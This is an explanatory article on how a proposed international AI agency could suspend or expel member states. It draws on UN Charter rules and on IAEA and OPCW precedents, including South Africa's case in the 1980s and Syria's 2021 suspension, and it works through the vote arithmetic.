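# Suspending and expelling member states from an international AI agency

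## What does it mean to suspend or expel a state?

An international AI agency would be an organisation that states create by treaty to police the development of advanced artificial intelligence. None exists yet, but several groups have published draft treaties, statutes or detailed proposals for one. In broad terms, the agency would set limits on training, the stage in which developers run vast amounts of data through specialised chips to produce an AI model. It would also track those chips and send inspectors into the data centres that house them. A government that joined would accept the limits and admit the inspectors. In return, it would get a say over the rules and some assurance that its rivals were obeying them.

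Designers of such an agency look to nuclear and chemical weapons bodies, which already do similar work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that governments do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which began work in 1997, oversees the destruction of chemical weapons and inspects chemical plants. Like uranium and industrial chemicals, advanced chips have legitimate uses, so governments cannot simply ban them, and inspectors can count or weigh them. The analogy has limits, because a thief can quickly copy a stolen AI model but not stolen plutonium. Both organisations can suspend a member's rights, but neither can expel a member.

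Organisations of this kind usually have two political organs. Every member has a seat and one vote in the plenary, which is the General Conference at the IAEA and the Conference of the States Parties at the OPCW. A smaller executive organ, such as the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors or the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, runs things between plenary sessions. For the gravest penalties, the executive organ typically recommends and the plenary decides. According to the United Nations record of practice under its Charter, the International Court of Justice said in 1962 that the Security Council can only recommend suspending or expelling a UN member, and that the General Assembly decides. The Assembly cannot act without the Council's recommendation.

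The majority required in the plenary is often two-thirds of members "present and voting", which counts only yes and no votes. If 150 delegations attend and 60 vote yes, 30 vote no and 60 abstain, the yes votes are two-thirds of the 90 counted. The motion passes with the support of 40% of the delegations present.

### The measures, from mildest to harshest

The lightest measure is loss of the vote for unpaid dues. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member has no vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal or exceed what it owed for the preceding two full years. The IAEA Statute has a nearly identical rule. The state keeps its seat and its right to speak, and it still owes the money. The penalty takes effect without a vote. Members vote only to excuse a state that could not help falling behind, as the Assembly did for Bolivia and Sao Tome and Principe. A United Nations press release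 reports that both may vote until the end of the eightieth session. The penalty is also narrow. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanon, South Sudan Lose UN Voting Rights Over Dues* reports that Gabon lost its Assembly vote while serving on the Security Council and kept its vote there.

Because the rule works automatically, it applies to even the most powerful members. In September 2026, a week before the Assembly convened, the United States paid $725 million towards the UN's regular budget and so kept its vote. It still owed that budget $1.312 billion, as Arab News' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026) reported.

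Losing an election to the executive organ can work as a penalty, although it is not formally one, since no state has a right to an elected seat. In November 2023 Russia, Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania competed for three Eastern European seats on the OPCW's Executive Council, and Russia came last. Russia had never been without a seat before, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023). It ran again in November 2025 and lost, with 51 votes against 122 for Slovenia and 107 for Slovakia, according to TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*. Ukraine also won a seat, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW*.

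A state that loses an election to the executive organ can no longer help shape what that organ recommends. It still votes in the plenary, pays its dues and admits inspectors. The voters need not prove a violation or give any reason. The IAEA partly protects its technically advanced members from losing their seats this way. Under its Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member in each listed region where none of those ten is located, and the plenary elects only the remaining Board members.

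Members can also reject a delegation's credentials, the papers that entitle it to speak for its state. Checking credentials should only mean confirming that the proper authority signed them, but members can vote down the papers of a government they abhor. By October 1974 a majority of the UN General Assembly had rejected South Africa's credentials at four sessions because of apartheid, its system of legally enforced racial segregation and white rule. A state whose credentials are rejected can lose its place at a meeting or a session, but it remains a member with all its obligations. Costa Rica, which sat on the Credentials Committee, opposed the practice. Its delegate argued at the UN Security Council's *Eighteen Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1974) that papers in proper form should be accepted, and that only the Charter's articles on suspension and expulsion could deprive a state of membership.

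Withdrawing assistance takes away a state's benefits but not its vote. At the IAEA, it follows a non-compliance finding, which is a formal decision by an organ that a state has broken its obligations. Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct the breach and informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not do so within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the agency's help and call for the return of materials and equipment, without a vote of the plenary. The state keeps its seat, and it must still pay dues and accept the inspections it has agreed to. The effect depends on how much help the state was receiving. Losing assistance may hurt a poor country with one research reactor more than losing its vote would, but it may have little effect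 on a nuclear power.

Suspension is the temporary loss of some or all rights of membership. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, asked the IAEA's lawyers what that would mean in practice. The lawyers' *Legal Opinion on the Suspension of a Member State* (1988) concluded that a suspended state could not attend or vote in the General Conference, stand for election to the Board, receive technical or financial aid, or get the documents that the secretariat routinely sends to members. It would probably also lose research contracts, sales to the agency and the chance to host the agency's meetings.

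A suspended state remains a member, so it still owes its annual contribution and must respect the agency's legal immunities. Its safeguards agreements, the separate treaties under which inspectors verify its nuclear material, also stay in force. The lawyers regarded suspension as a way to put pressure on a state while leaving open a later decision to restore its rights.

Expulsion ends membership against the state's will. The state loses all its membership rights unless it reapplies and the members readmit it. Its duties as a member also end, except for existing debts and commitments in separate treaties. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 after the invasion of Finland. The UN has never expelled a member (Wikipedia, *Expulsion from the United Nations*).

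### Articles 5 and 6 of the UN Charter

The UN Charter provides for the two harshest measures, suspension and expulsion. Under Article 5, the General Assembly may suspend the rights and privileges of a member "against which preventive or enforcement action has been taken by the Security Council". The Council must first recommend the suspension, and only the Council may restore the member's rights and privileges. Under Article 6, the Assembly may expel a member that "has persistently violated the Principles" of the Charter, again on the Council's recommendation.

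A state can be suspended only if the Council is already taking measures against it, because the target of collective action should not help direct the organisation taking it. Expulsion requires a long record of conduct but no earlier Council action. Under the text, a persistent violator that the Council has never acted against can therefore be expelled but cannot merely have its rights suspended. An expelled state that wished to return would have to apply under Article 4, which requires another Council recommendation and another Assembly decision.

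Five states, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, sit permanently on the fifteen-member Security Council, and each can veto any decision that is not procedural. McWhinney (1976), in *Credentials of State Delegations to the U.N.*, explains that membership counts as a matter of substance, so the veto applies. A permanent member can therefore block its own suspension or expulsion, or an ally's, however many other states want it. Under Article 5, it can also veto the enforcement action that must come before a suspension.

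In September 1974 the General Assembly asked the Security Council to review South Africa's relationship with the UN, and Kenya, Mauritania, Cameroon and Iraq proposed expelling the country immediately under Article 6. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Adding to the record a failed 1974 proposal to expel South Africa*, count thirty-eight countries that spoke in favour. On 30 October ten of the fifteen Council members voted yes, one more than a resolution needs, but France, the United Kingdom and the United States vetoed it. Kenya's delegate had protested before the vote that one vote's power to override fourteen others does not make it right. Britain's delegate rejected the suggestion that the Western permanent members should stand aside.

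After a veto in the Security Council blocked South Africa's expulsion, its opponents returned to challenging its credentials in the General Assembly, where no veto applies. In November 1974 the Assembly's president ruled that the rejection of South Africa's credentials barred its delegation from the session, and the Assembly upheld the ruling. South Africa legally remained a member but did not return to its seat until apartheid ended. The UN never took action against it under Article 5 or 6, as the United Nations record of practice confirms.

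The same record describes another case in which the UN bypassed the Charter's articles on suspension and expulsion. In 1992 the Security Council took the view that the old Yugoslavia had ceased to exist and that the new federation of Serbia and Montenegro could not automatically inherit its seat. On the Council's recommendation, the Assembly decided that the federation should apply for membership and take no part in the Assembly's work in the meantime. Several states, including Russia, Kenya, Botswana and Zambia, called this de facto expulsion. France and the United States answered that a non-member plainly cannot participate. The UN's Legal Counsel held that the Assembly had neither ended nor suspended Yugoslavia's membership, which left the federation in a position that neither article describes. Ghana's delegate argued that strict adherence to the Charter's membership rules is the only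 sure protection for small and vulnerable states.

### Exclusion against inclusion

In the 1974 debate on expelling South Africa from the UN, delegates disagreed about how expulsion would affect the UN's influence, though none defended apartheid. Their arguments apply to any organisation that can exclude members.

John Scali, for the United States, told the UN Security Council that expulsion would assure the most hardened racists in South Africa that they had been right to ignore the UN. "History holds no example of a pariah State that reformed itself in exile," he said. The UN wanted South Africa to leave Namibia, which it was occupying illegally, and France thought that expelling the government in control there was unlikely to speed that up. Britain's Ivor Richard accepted that expulsion would be right for a government beyond all persuasion, but warned that the UN would lose influence over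 any member it expelled. All three feared the precedent, because many governments had violated the Charter and a majority that had expelled one could go on to expel others.

Supporters of expulsion thought this influence was imaginary. Mauritania's delegate said that for fourteen years African states had accepted the Council's compromises and its warnings to South Africa, with no result. Cameroon's delegate argued that expulsion would deter imitators, restore the UN's credibility and rally world opinion behind the democratic forces inside South Africa. Iraq's delegate pointed out that South Africa could apply again once it complied. Several of these delegates also accused the Western powers of protecting their trade with South Africa, and Richard retorted that some of the accusers traded there too. These accusations did not show which side was right about how South Africa would respond to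 expulsion, and because of the vetoes, the two sides' predictions were never tested.

Excluding a state from an inspection agency has a more concrete drawback than excluding it from the UN, because the state may escape inspectors and not just speeches and resolutions. Every other member then knows less about what it is doing. With AI, the violator that worries the others most would probably be a state with a great many chips, which is also where they would most want inspectors. Yet if the agency lets such a state keep voting on the rules it breaks and receiving benefits, the other members have little reason to comply.

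Suspension on the IAEA model is a compromise between these two dangers, because the state loses rights but keeps its duties. Its weakness is that any IAEA member may withdraw by written notice, and one that has lost its vote and its aid while still paying dues has less reason to stay. If the state leaves, the agency's remaining powers over it depend largely on where the duty to admit inspectors is written. The IAEA lawyers noted that safeguards agreements have never depended on membership, so they can outlast a state's departure. If an AI agency's inspection rights existed only as a term of membership, they would end when the state left.

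## How does suspension work at the International Atomic Energy Agency?

Under Article XIX.A of the IAEA Statute, a member that has fallen behind on its dues loses its vote. Article XIX.B allows the General Conference to suspend a member for misconduct, but it appears never to have done so. It came closest with South Africa. The Board of Governors recommended suspending the country in 1987, and the General Conference then put off the suspension four times. Members have usually penalised a state by other means, such as giving its Board seat to another state, rejecting its credentials or cutting off its assistance.

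### What Article XIX requires

Under paragraph A, a member two years in arrears has no vote "in the Agency", which, read literally, covers both the Board and the General Conference. Requests to be excused are routine, and IAEA's *GC documents archives* include a decision from the 1987 session on restoring voting rights.

Paragraph B applies to a member that has "persistently violated" the Statute or an agreement it made under the Statute, such as a safeguards agreement. The Board must first recommend suspension, and the General Conference must then approve it by two-thirds of the members present and voting. The Board decides by simple majority, with a quorum of two-thirds of its members. On a 35-member Board, the quorum is 24, so 13 votes are enough if only 24 members attend and all vote. The two-thirds rule in the General Conference is therefore the accused state's main protection.

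Suspension also appears in Article XII.C, which covers breaches of safeguards. Under that article, an inspector's report can lead to a non-compliance finding by the Board and then, if the state does not correct the breach, to the loss of assistance. The last sentence adds that the agency "may also, in accordance with article XIX, suspend any non-complying member". The reference to Article XIX seems to bring in that article's whole test, including the requirement that violations be persistent, and not just its voting procedure. However, the sentence omits the word "persistently", so it could be read as a separate and easier ground for suspension. The difference may be small in practice, because a state that has failed to correct a breach within the reasonable time the Board gave it has already been in violation for a while.

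A non-compliance finding can lead to suspension, but paragraph B does not require such a finding. The Board recommended suspending South Africa without finding that it had broken a safeguards agreement.

### How would a suspended state get its rights back?

Article XIX.B of the Statute does not specify which rights a suspended state loses or how it recovers them, so the list of lost rights in the 1988 legal opinion is an inference. The lawyers were surest about rights the Statute clearly ties to membership, such as the vote, and inferred others, such as research contracts, from the agency's practice. The Group of 77 had asked for the opinion while the General Conference was considering South Africa's case.

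The IAEA's lawyers assumed that restoring a suspended member would need action by both the Board and the General Conference, because suspension does. However, neither the Statute nor the rules of procedure list restoration among the questions that need a two-thirds majority. A simple majority in the General Conference would therefore be enough, unless members first decided to require two-thirds.

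On this view it should be easier to restore a state's rights than to remove them. But a majority of the Board could still keep a state suspended by declining to recommend restoring its rights, even if most of the General Conference wanted to restore them. The lawyers wrote that members could lift a suspension once the reasons for it no longer existed, but the Statute sets no deadline for reviewing whether those reasons remain.

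The opinion was more definite about a suspended state's obligations. The state would still owe its dues, be bound by its safeguards agreements, and remain a party to multilateral conventions concluded under the agency's auspices. South Africa joined two of these conventions, on notification and assistance in nuclear accidents, in August 1987, two months after the Board recommended suspending it.

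In August 1986, South Africa proposed a safeguards agreement for a new uranium enrichment plant. Enrichment can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs. The draft allowed South Africa to end the agreement if the agency curtailed any of its rights as a member. Director General Hans Blix replied in March 1987 that the Board was unlikely to accept this condition because it appeared to derogate from the Statute. The United Nations' *Nuclear capability of South Africa* (1987) records the exchange. If the Board had agreed to the condition, South Africa could have legally removed the plant from inspection once it was suspended.

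### South Africa, 1977 to 1991

South Africa was a founding member of the agency. It lost its place on the Board in 1977, when the outgoing Board had to designate the African member most advanced in nuclear technology and chose Egypt. Sudan's delegate later explained that South Africa had set itself against the whole continent and was not fit to represent it. This reason was political, although the Statute's test for the seat is technical. The decision did not involve Article XIX, and South Africa kept its other rights.

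In November 1979 American diplomats in Vienna warned Washington that South Africa would probably be challenged at the General Conference in New Delhi. They could not tell whether its opponents would attack its credentials or try to expel it, which the Statute did not allow, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Austria*. Nigeria challenged the credentials, and the committee that examined them voted seven to six in Nigeria's favour, with one abstention. The full General Conference took up the matter on 5 December.

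The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Eleventh Plenary Meeting* (1980) contains the debate over South Africa's credentials. The Director General reminded delegates that the agency was already inspecting South Africa's only operating reactor and would soon inspect two nuclear power plants. Egypt's delegate argued that the South African government did not represent its population. Pakistan's delegate said that treating South Africa differently at the agency to keep it honouring its obligations would amount to giving in to blackmail. J. W. de Villiers, for South Africa, replied that the same authorities had issued his country's credentials for 22 previous sessions, and that the agency would regret the precedent.

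The General Conference rejected South Africa's credentials by 49 votes to 24, with nine abstentions. IAEA's *Examination of Delegates' Credentials* (1979) records that the Conference also barred the delegation from taking part. Finland's delegate objected that this amounted to suspending South Africa's membership rights, which members could do only under Article XIX. He was partly right, since a delegation that cannot take part in a session cannot vote there. But the decision covered only that meeting and did not affect South Africa's eligibility for assistance or its right to receive documents. Nigeria's approach required neither a Board recommendation nor proof of a violation.

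Several governments later tried to use Article XIX itself. In 1986 the General Conference debated asking the Board to recommend suspension. According to the IAEA record, one delegate objected that the General Conference should not impose a judgement on the Board. Tunisia proposed asking the Board only to "consider recommending" suspension.

The Board recommended suspending South Africa on 12 June 1987. It noted that South Africa had persistently refused to comply with General Conference resolutions calling on it to put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. It also argued that the agency's activities are based on the purposes and principles of the UN, so South Africa was persistently violating the Statute by continuing policies that violated those principles. Suspension would last until South Africa complied with the resolutions and conducted itself in accordance with the UN Charter.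 Members could have checked compliance with the resolutions by counting the facilities under inspection, but they would have had to judge the government's conduct as a whole to decide whether it met the Charter condition.

On 21 September, the day the General Conference opened, South Africa's president announced that his government was ready to negotiate about joining the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). States without nuclear weapons that join the NPT promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The president added that the nature of the negotiations would depend on the session's outcome. Four days later the General Conference postponed its decision on suspension for a year. It did so again in 1988, 1989 and 1990.

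The votes come from the IAEA's records of each session. These are the record of the 1979 meeting described above, the *Record of the Three Hundred and Second Plenary Meeting* (1988, covering the 1987 session), the *Record of the Three Hundred and Twelfth Plenary Meeting* (1988), the *Record of the Three Hundred and Twenty-Second Plenary Meeting* (1989) and the record for 1990.

| Year | Question put to the vote | Yes | No | Abstaining | Yes, as a share of yes and no votes |
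|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Reject South Africa's credentials | 49 | 24 | 9 | 67.1% |
| 1987 | Decide on suspension in 1988 | 60 | 28 | 4 | 68.2% |
| 1988 | Decide on suspension in 1989 | 58 | 27 | 4 | 68.2% |
| 1989 | Decide on suspension in 1990 | 59 | 26 | 4 | 69.4% |
| 1990 | Decide on suspension in 1991 | 54 | 26 | 3 | 67.5% |

All five results were just over two-thirds, though each vote needed only a simple majority. A vote on suspension itself might still have failed. The share would have fallen below two-thirds if two supporters had voted no in 1988, or if one had in 1990. Some supporters of postponement also had reservations about suspension. Argentina said it had voted yes mainly to condemn South Africa's violations of the UN Charter, and that it still opposed forcing safeguards on anyone. Mexico hoped that South Africa would act in time to make suspension unnecessary. India's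 delegate said in 1988 that the African states had dropped a tougher first draft because more than a third of those voting would probably have opposed it.

Opposition to suspending South Africa came mostly from Western governments, nearly all of which explicitly condemned apartheid. They disagreed with the African states about the law and about the likely effect on inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about suspension. In 1987 an American official called it baffling that Moscow could vote to exclude South Africa, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Clash over S.A. at atomic agency talks*.

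On inspections, the United States argued that suspension would call existing safeguards into question and make it harder to extend them to new plants. Costa Rica pointed out that South Africa was a major uranium exporter, so other countries also stood to lose information. Cuba answered that suspension would not release South Africa from any of its obligations, and the lawyers' opinion later confirmed this. But the opinion covered only agreements already in force. South Africa had accepted inspections at a research reactor and a power station, but not yet at its enrichment plants, which worried other members most. Japan feared that suspension would end any chance of progress in talks about those plants. Tanzania's delegate doubted that South Africa would ever accept inspections there anyway.

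By 1990 South Africa was beginning to change, and the African states softened their resolution. Sudan's delegate explained that "vehemently condemns" had become "deplores" and "persistent refusal to comply" had become "non-compliance", and he presented the changes as a conciliatory gesture. The new wording dropped "persistent", the word closest to the legal test in Article XIX.B, but the resolution still called for a decision on suspension the following year.

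South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 and signed a safeguards agreement soon afterwards. In September the General Conference asked the Director General to verify that South Africa had declared all its nuclear installations and material. The resolution, the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1991), does not mention suspension. The General Conference had never voted on the Board's recommendation itself.

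### Israel and North Korea

De Villiers's warning about precedent soon proved right. In June 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under the agency's safeguards, and that September the General Conference cut off technical assistance to Israel. Article XII.C fits this case badly because it allows the Board to withdraw help from a state that has broken the conditions attached to its own nuclear projects, whereas Israel had attacked another country's reactor.

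In 1982 Iraq challenged Israel's credentials. According to the IAEA record, Iraq's delegate cited Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights and Jerusalem and said the case was no different from South Africa's. The General Conference narrowly rejected the credentials. The American delegation walked out, and the United States, the agency's largest contributor, stopped taking part in the agency's work until the following year, when it had assurances that Israel remained a full member. As with South Africa, Israel's opponents had excluded a delegation without the two-thirds majority that Article XIX.B requires for suspension.

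In 1985 the agency averted another American walkout, this time over an Arab motion for sanctions against Israel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World Atom Agency Asks End to Nuclear Ties With S. Africa*. By 1988 the challenge to Israel's credentials had become a formality. Arab states, Iran, Malaysia and Pakistan recorded their reservations, and the General Conference then accepted the credentials without a vote. At the same meeting Pakistan questioned whether Afghanistan's delegation represented its country, and the Afghan and Soviet delegates replied angrily. Once members treat credentials as a judgement on a government, they can raise the same objection against many other governments.

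North Korea's case followed Article XII.C more closely. The Board found it in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement in 1993, after it refused to let inspectors visit two sites. On 10 June 1994 the Board suspended all assistance except medical projects. Three days later North Korea withdrew from the agency, as any member may under Article XVIII. It remained a party to the NPT, and the agency held that its safeguards agreement was still in force. In practice, inspectors had only the access that North Korea allowed.

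The Board had not tried to suspend North Korea's membership rights, so the country's vote in the General Conference was not at stake. North Korea left after a milder measure, the loss of assistance. It is hard to say how much this contributed to its decision, because the withdrawal came at the end of a long dispute in which it also faced the threat of UN sanctions. The case does show that a state may leave before the agency imposes its harshest penalty.

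### What counts as a persistent violation?

The definitions in Article XX of the Statute cover only nuclear materials, so they don't explain what "persistently" means. It could refer to one breach that goes on for years or to a series of separate breaches. Either way, it seems to rule out suspension for a single violation that the state promptly corrects, however grave, which makes the penalty poorly suited to a sudden emergency.

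South Africa's conduct was clearly persistent, since the government had refused the same demands for years, but members disagreed about whether it had violated the Statute. South Africa told the agency in February 1987 that it had always upheld the Statute, and that the agency could require members only to respect the Statute and their own agreements. The United States agreed on the law. Its delegate, Richard Kennedy, argued that the Statute did not incorporate the UN Charter, and that judging violations of the Charter was a matter for the Security Council.

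The text better supports this side. The Board relied on Article III.B.1, which requires the agency to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles. But that article binds the agency, not its members, as a delegate had pointed out in 1986. The Board also relied on Article IV.B, under which members consider an applicant's willingness to follow the UN Charter before they admit it. Algeria's delegate read this as a continuing condition of membership. That reading is possible, but the article concerns admission, and South Africa, as a founding member, never went through that procedure.

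It is also unclear whether a member violates the Statute by ignoring a General Conference resolution, since Article V.D lets the Conference make "recommendations" to members. Argentina, Brazil and India, which voted with the African states, insisted that safeguards were voluntary. Australia's delegate added that several other members had also stayed outside the NPT and refused full safeguards, so suspending only South Africa would be selective.

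Iran fits the wording much better than South Africa did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), the agency began investigating in 2002 and uncovered various secret nuclear activities, some of which violated Iran's safeguards agreement. The Board first found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005. Under Article XII.C, the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, but it gave Iran more time and did not refer the case until February 2006. In March 2007, Iran stopped following a rule it had accepted in 2003 on giving early notice of new facilities.

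There was a respectable case for suspending Iran under Article XIX.B, because the Board had formally found that Iran breached its safeguards agreement and the dispute had gone on for years. The Board instead relied on the Security Council, which adopted six resolutions on Iran. The Council can impose economic sanctions, which are likely to hurt a government more than losing its vote at the agency. Suspension would also have given Iran a grievance at a time when the agency wanted more access. In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance and again did not recommend suspension.

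Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022, and the Board has passed resolutions calling on Russia to return it. Ukrainian officials have urged other members to restrict Russia's rights at the agency. But the Statute has no rule against attacking or occupying another country's reactor. A case for suspending Russia under Article XIX.B would probably have to rest on the principles of the UN Charter, an argument the United States and its allies rejected when it was used against South Africa. By the end of 2025 the Board had not recommended suspending either Russia or Iran.

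### Who judges, and can the accused state answer?

The governments that propose a suspension also decide whether a violation has occurred and whether it is persistent, with no independent panel involved. The lawyers could have advised on those questions in 1988, but the Group of 77 had asked them only about the consequences of suspension and how a suspension could end.

A suspended member may be able to seek review under Article XVII of the Statute. Disputes about the Statute's meaning that the parties cannot settle by negotiation go to the International Court of Justice, unless they agree on another method. Only states can be parties to cases there, so a suspended member would have to sue other members rather than the agency itself. The Board and the General Conference can each ask the court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it, but the accused state cannot request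 one on its own. The Statute does not provide for delaying a suspension while the court considers it.

A recommendation from the Board does not expire. In June 1987 the Board recommended suspending South Africa. The General Conference considered that recommendation in four successive years and treated the original text as still valid each time. The Board did not have to decide again whether South Africa's conduct met the test for suspension, even though elected Board members serve only two years and South Africa's policies were changing.

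Article XIX.B gives the accused state no right to be told the charges, see the evidence or receive a reasoned decision. Article XII.C protects the state slightly more, because the Board must call on it to correct a breach and allow it a reasonable time before cutting assistance. Otherwise the state has only the rights of any member. It can speak in the General Conference if its delegation is there, and the Statute does not stop it from voting on its own case. In 1979 de Villiers spoke in his country's defence, asked for a roll-call and voted against the proposal.

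South Africa lost its Board seat in 1977, so it had no vote when the Board judged it in 1987. It does not appear in the roll-calls on suspension from 1987 to 1990. More than twenty delegations spoke before the 1988 vote, but South Africa's did not. It presented its case to that meeting only in a document that its representative in Vienna had asked the agency to circulate.

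## How did the chemical weapons organisation suspend Syria and restore its rights?

The OPCW has suspended a member for misconduct, which the IAEA appears never to have done. In April 2021 its plenary, the Conference of the States Parties, suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office. Investigators had found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine and sarin, a nerve agent, on the town of Ltamenah. The suspension was the organisation's first since it began work in 1997, according to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021). Syria got its rights back in July 2026, nineteen months after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad.

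### What the Convention allows

Members cannot expel a state from the OPCW. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII*, every state that joins the treaty belongs to the organisation, and a party "shall not be deprived of its membership". This keeps membership and treaty duties together. An expelled state would either still owe duties to an organisation it no longer belonged to or escape the ban on chemical weapons.

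Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention also takes away the vote of a member that is two years behind on its dues, as the IAEA Statute does. *Article XII* covers misconduct. Its second paragraph applies when the Executive Council has asked a state to correct a compliance problem and the state has missed the Council's deadline. If the Council recommends it, the Conference may then "restrict or suspend" the state's rights and privileges until the state takes the action needed to meet its obligations.

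The IAEA can suspend only a state that has "persistently violated" its duties, whereas the OPCW can suspend a state for a single breach it leaves uncorrected. Strictly, OPCW members do not need a finding of non-compliance. The Council can ask a state to act on a situation "raising problems" with compliance, and the state can be suspended if it fails to do what the Council asked. This makes the case for suspension easier to prove, but it gives considerable power to whoever drafts the requests.

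The voting rule in the Council partly offsets this. Decisions of substance need two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. In the Conference, members should first try to reach consensus. If they can't, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours while seeking agreement. After that, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

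Members do not have to use their power to suspend. Libya, Russia and the United States missed the final deadline of 29 April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons, but the Conference suspended none of them. Instead it expressed concern, asked for regular reports and reviewed progress every year (OPCW, *Report of the Twenty-Fifth Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, 2021). The American stockpile, the last one still awaiting destruction in 2021, was at least declared and under inspection.

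Article XII also lets the Conference recommend that members take collective measures against a state whose banned activities may seriously damage the Convention's object and purpose. In cases of "particular gravity", the Conference must bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

### From the attacks to the Council's deadline

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and agreed to give up its chemical weapons. By 2018 inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it had declared, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Ninety-Fourth Session of the Executive Council* (2020). But the secretariat could not confirm that Syria had declared everything, and chemical attacks continued. *Sanctioning Syria*, an analysis on the disarmament blog The Trench, reports more than 300 chemical attacks by the Syrian government between 2014 and 2018, most of them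 with chlorine.

The OPCW's fact-finders could establish whether somebody had used a chemical weapon, but they had no mandate to say who. From 2015 a joint team of the OPCW and the UN named those responsible, usually the Syrian military. Russia used its Security Council veto to end the team's work in November 2017, after the team blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Other members then called a special session of the Conference, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to create the Investigation and Identification Team inside the OPCW.

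The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017. It concluded that Syrian jets dropped sarin bombs on 24 and 30 March, affecting at least 76 people, and that a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the hospital roof on 25 March, affecting at least 30 more. The standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal conviction requires. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the secretariat had never before formally accused a party of using chemical weapons.

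Three months later, 40 delegations proposed a Council decision, EC-94/DEC.2, that gave Syria 90 days to meet three demands. It had to declare the facilities where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah. It also had to declare any chemical weapons and production facilities it still possessed, and resolve every outstanding question about its original declaration. Quinn and Masterson put the number of those questions at 19.

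The Council adopted the decision on 9 July 2020 with 29 votes in favour, one more than the 28 it needed. China, Iran and Russia voted against, and nine members abstained, including India, Nigeria and South Africa. Syria did not sit on the Council, so it could not vote, but it spoke as an observer before and after the decision.

EC-94/DEC.2 also recommended that the Conference take action under Article XII at its next session if the Director-General reported that Syria had not completed all the measures. His report would trigger the recommendation, so supporters did not have to win a second close vote in the Council. This could put him in a difficult position in a disputed case, because someone has to judge whether a state has really "resolved" a question about its declaration.

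Director-General Fernando Arias wrote to Syria's deputy foreign minister on 20 July to explain the three demands and offer the secretariat's help, but received no reply. On 14 October he reported in the OPCW's *Implementation of EC-94/DEC.2 on Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2020) that Syria had met none of them.

The demand about Ltamenah was based on the assumption that Syria had carried out the attacks. The Syrian government had always denied using chemical weapons, so it could not comply without confessing, and The Trench observes that it chose to keep up the denial. A wrongly accused state could never meet a demand of this kind, because it would have no such facilities to declare. It would stay suspended until the Council or the Conference changed the terms.

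### What Syria lost and what it kept

Because of the pandemic, the Conference split its session in two and left the Syrian question to the second part, in April 2021. The proposal, which France led and 46 delegations supported, became decision C-25/DEC.9 on 21 April. According to the text of the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), Syria lost the right to:

- vote in the Conference and the Council;
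- stand for election to the Council;
- hold any office in the Conference, the Council or their subsidiary organs.

Syria remained a member with all its obligations, including declaring and destroying its weapons and admitting inspectors. As Abdulghany points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, it could still attend meetings and submit documents. The decision lists the rights it suspends, so Syria presumably kept every other right, such as the right to technical assistance from the secretariat. Syria could also still get the Council to meet. In July 2025, the Director-General convened a special meeting after Qatar's representative requested one on Syria's behalf (OPCW, 2025).

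This was a much lighter penalty than the one the IAEA's lawyers described in 1988, under which a suspended state could not attend the General Conference. Letting a suspended state attend meetings allows other members to question it there, but it also means the state loses very little. Syria did not sit on the Council, so it immediately lost only its vote, one of 193 in the Conference, and the chance to compete for posts. Meijer calls the suspension largely symbolic in *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*.

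### How 45% of the members made a two-thirds majority

The Conference suspended Syria by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Under the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the States Parties* (2013), abstentions do not count, so the proposal needed two-thirds of the 102 yes and no votes. It would have failed if the rules had counted abstentions or required two-thirds of all member states.

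| Members counted | Number | Yes votes as a share | Yes votes needed for two-thirds | Result for 87 yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those voting yes or no (the actual rule) | 102 | 85% | 68 | Passes with 19 to spare |
| All those taking part, including abstainers | 136 | 64% | 91 | Fails by 4 |
| The whole membership | 193 | 45% | 129 | Fails by 42 |

The last row applies the kind of rule that the Council uses. The nine abstentions in the Council in July 2020 counted against the proposal and nearly defeated it, but the 34 abstentions in the Conference had no effect. To stop the suspension, Syria's supporters needed 44 votes against, so they would have had to persuade 29 of the 34 abstainers to vote no.

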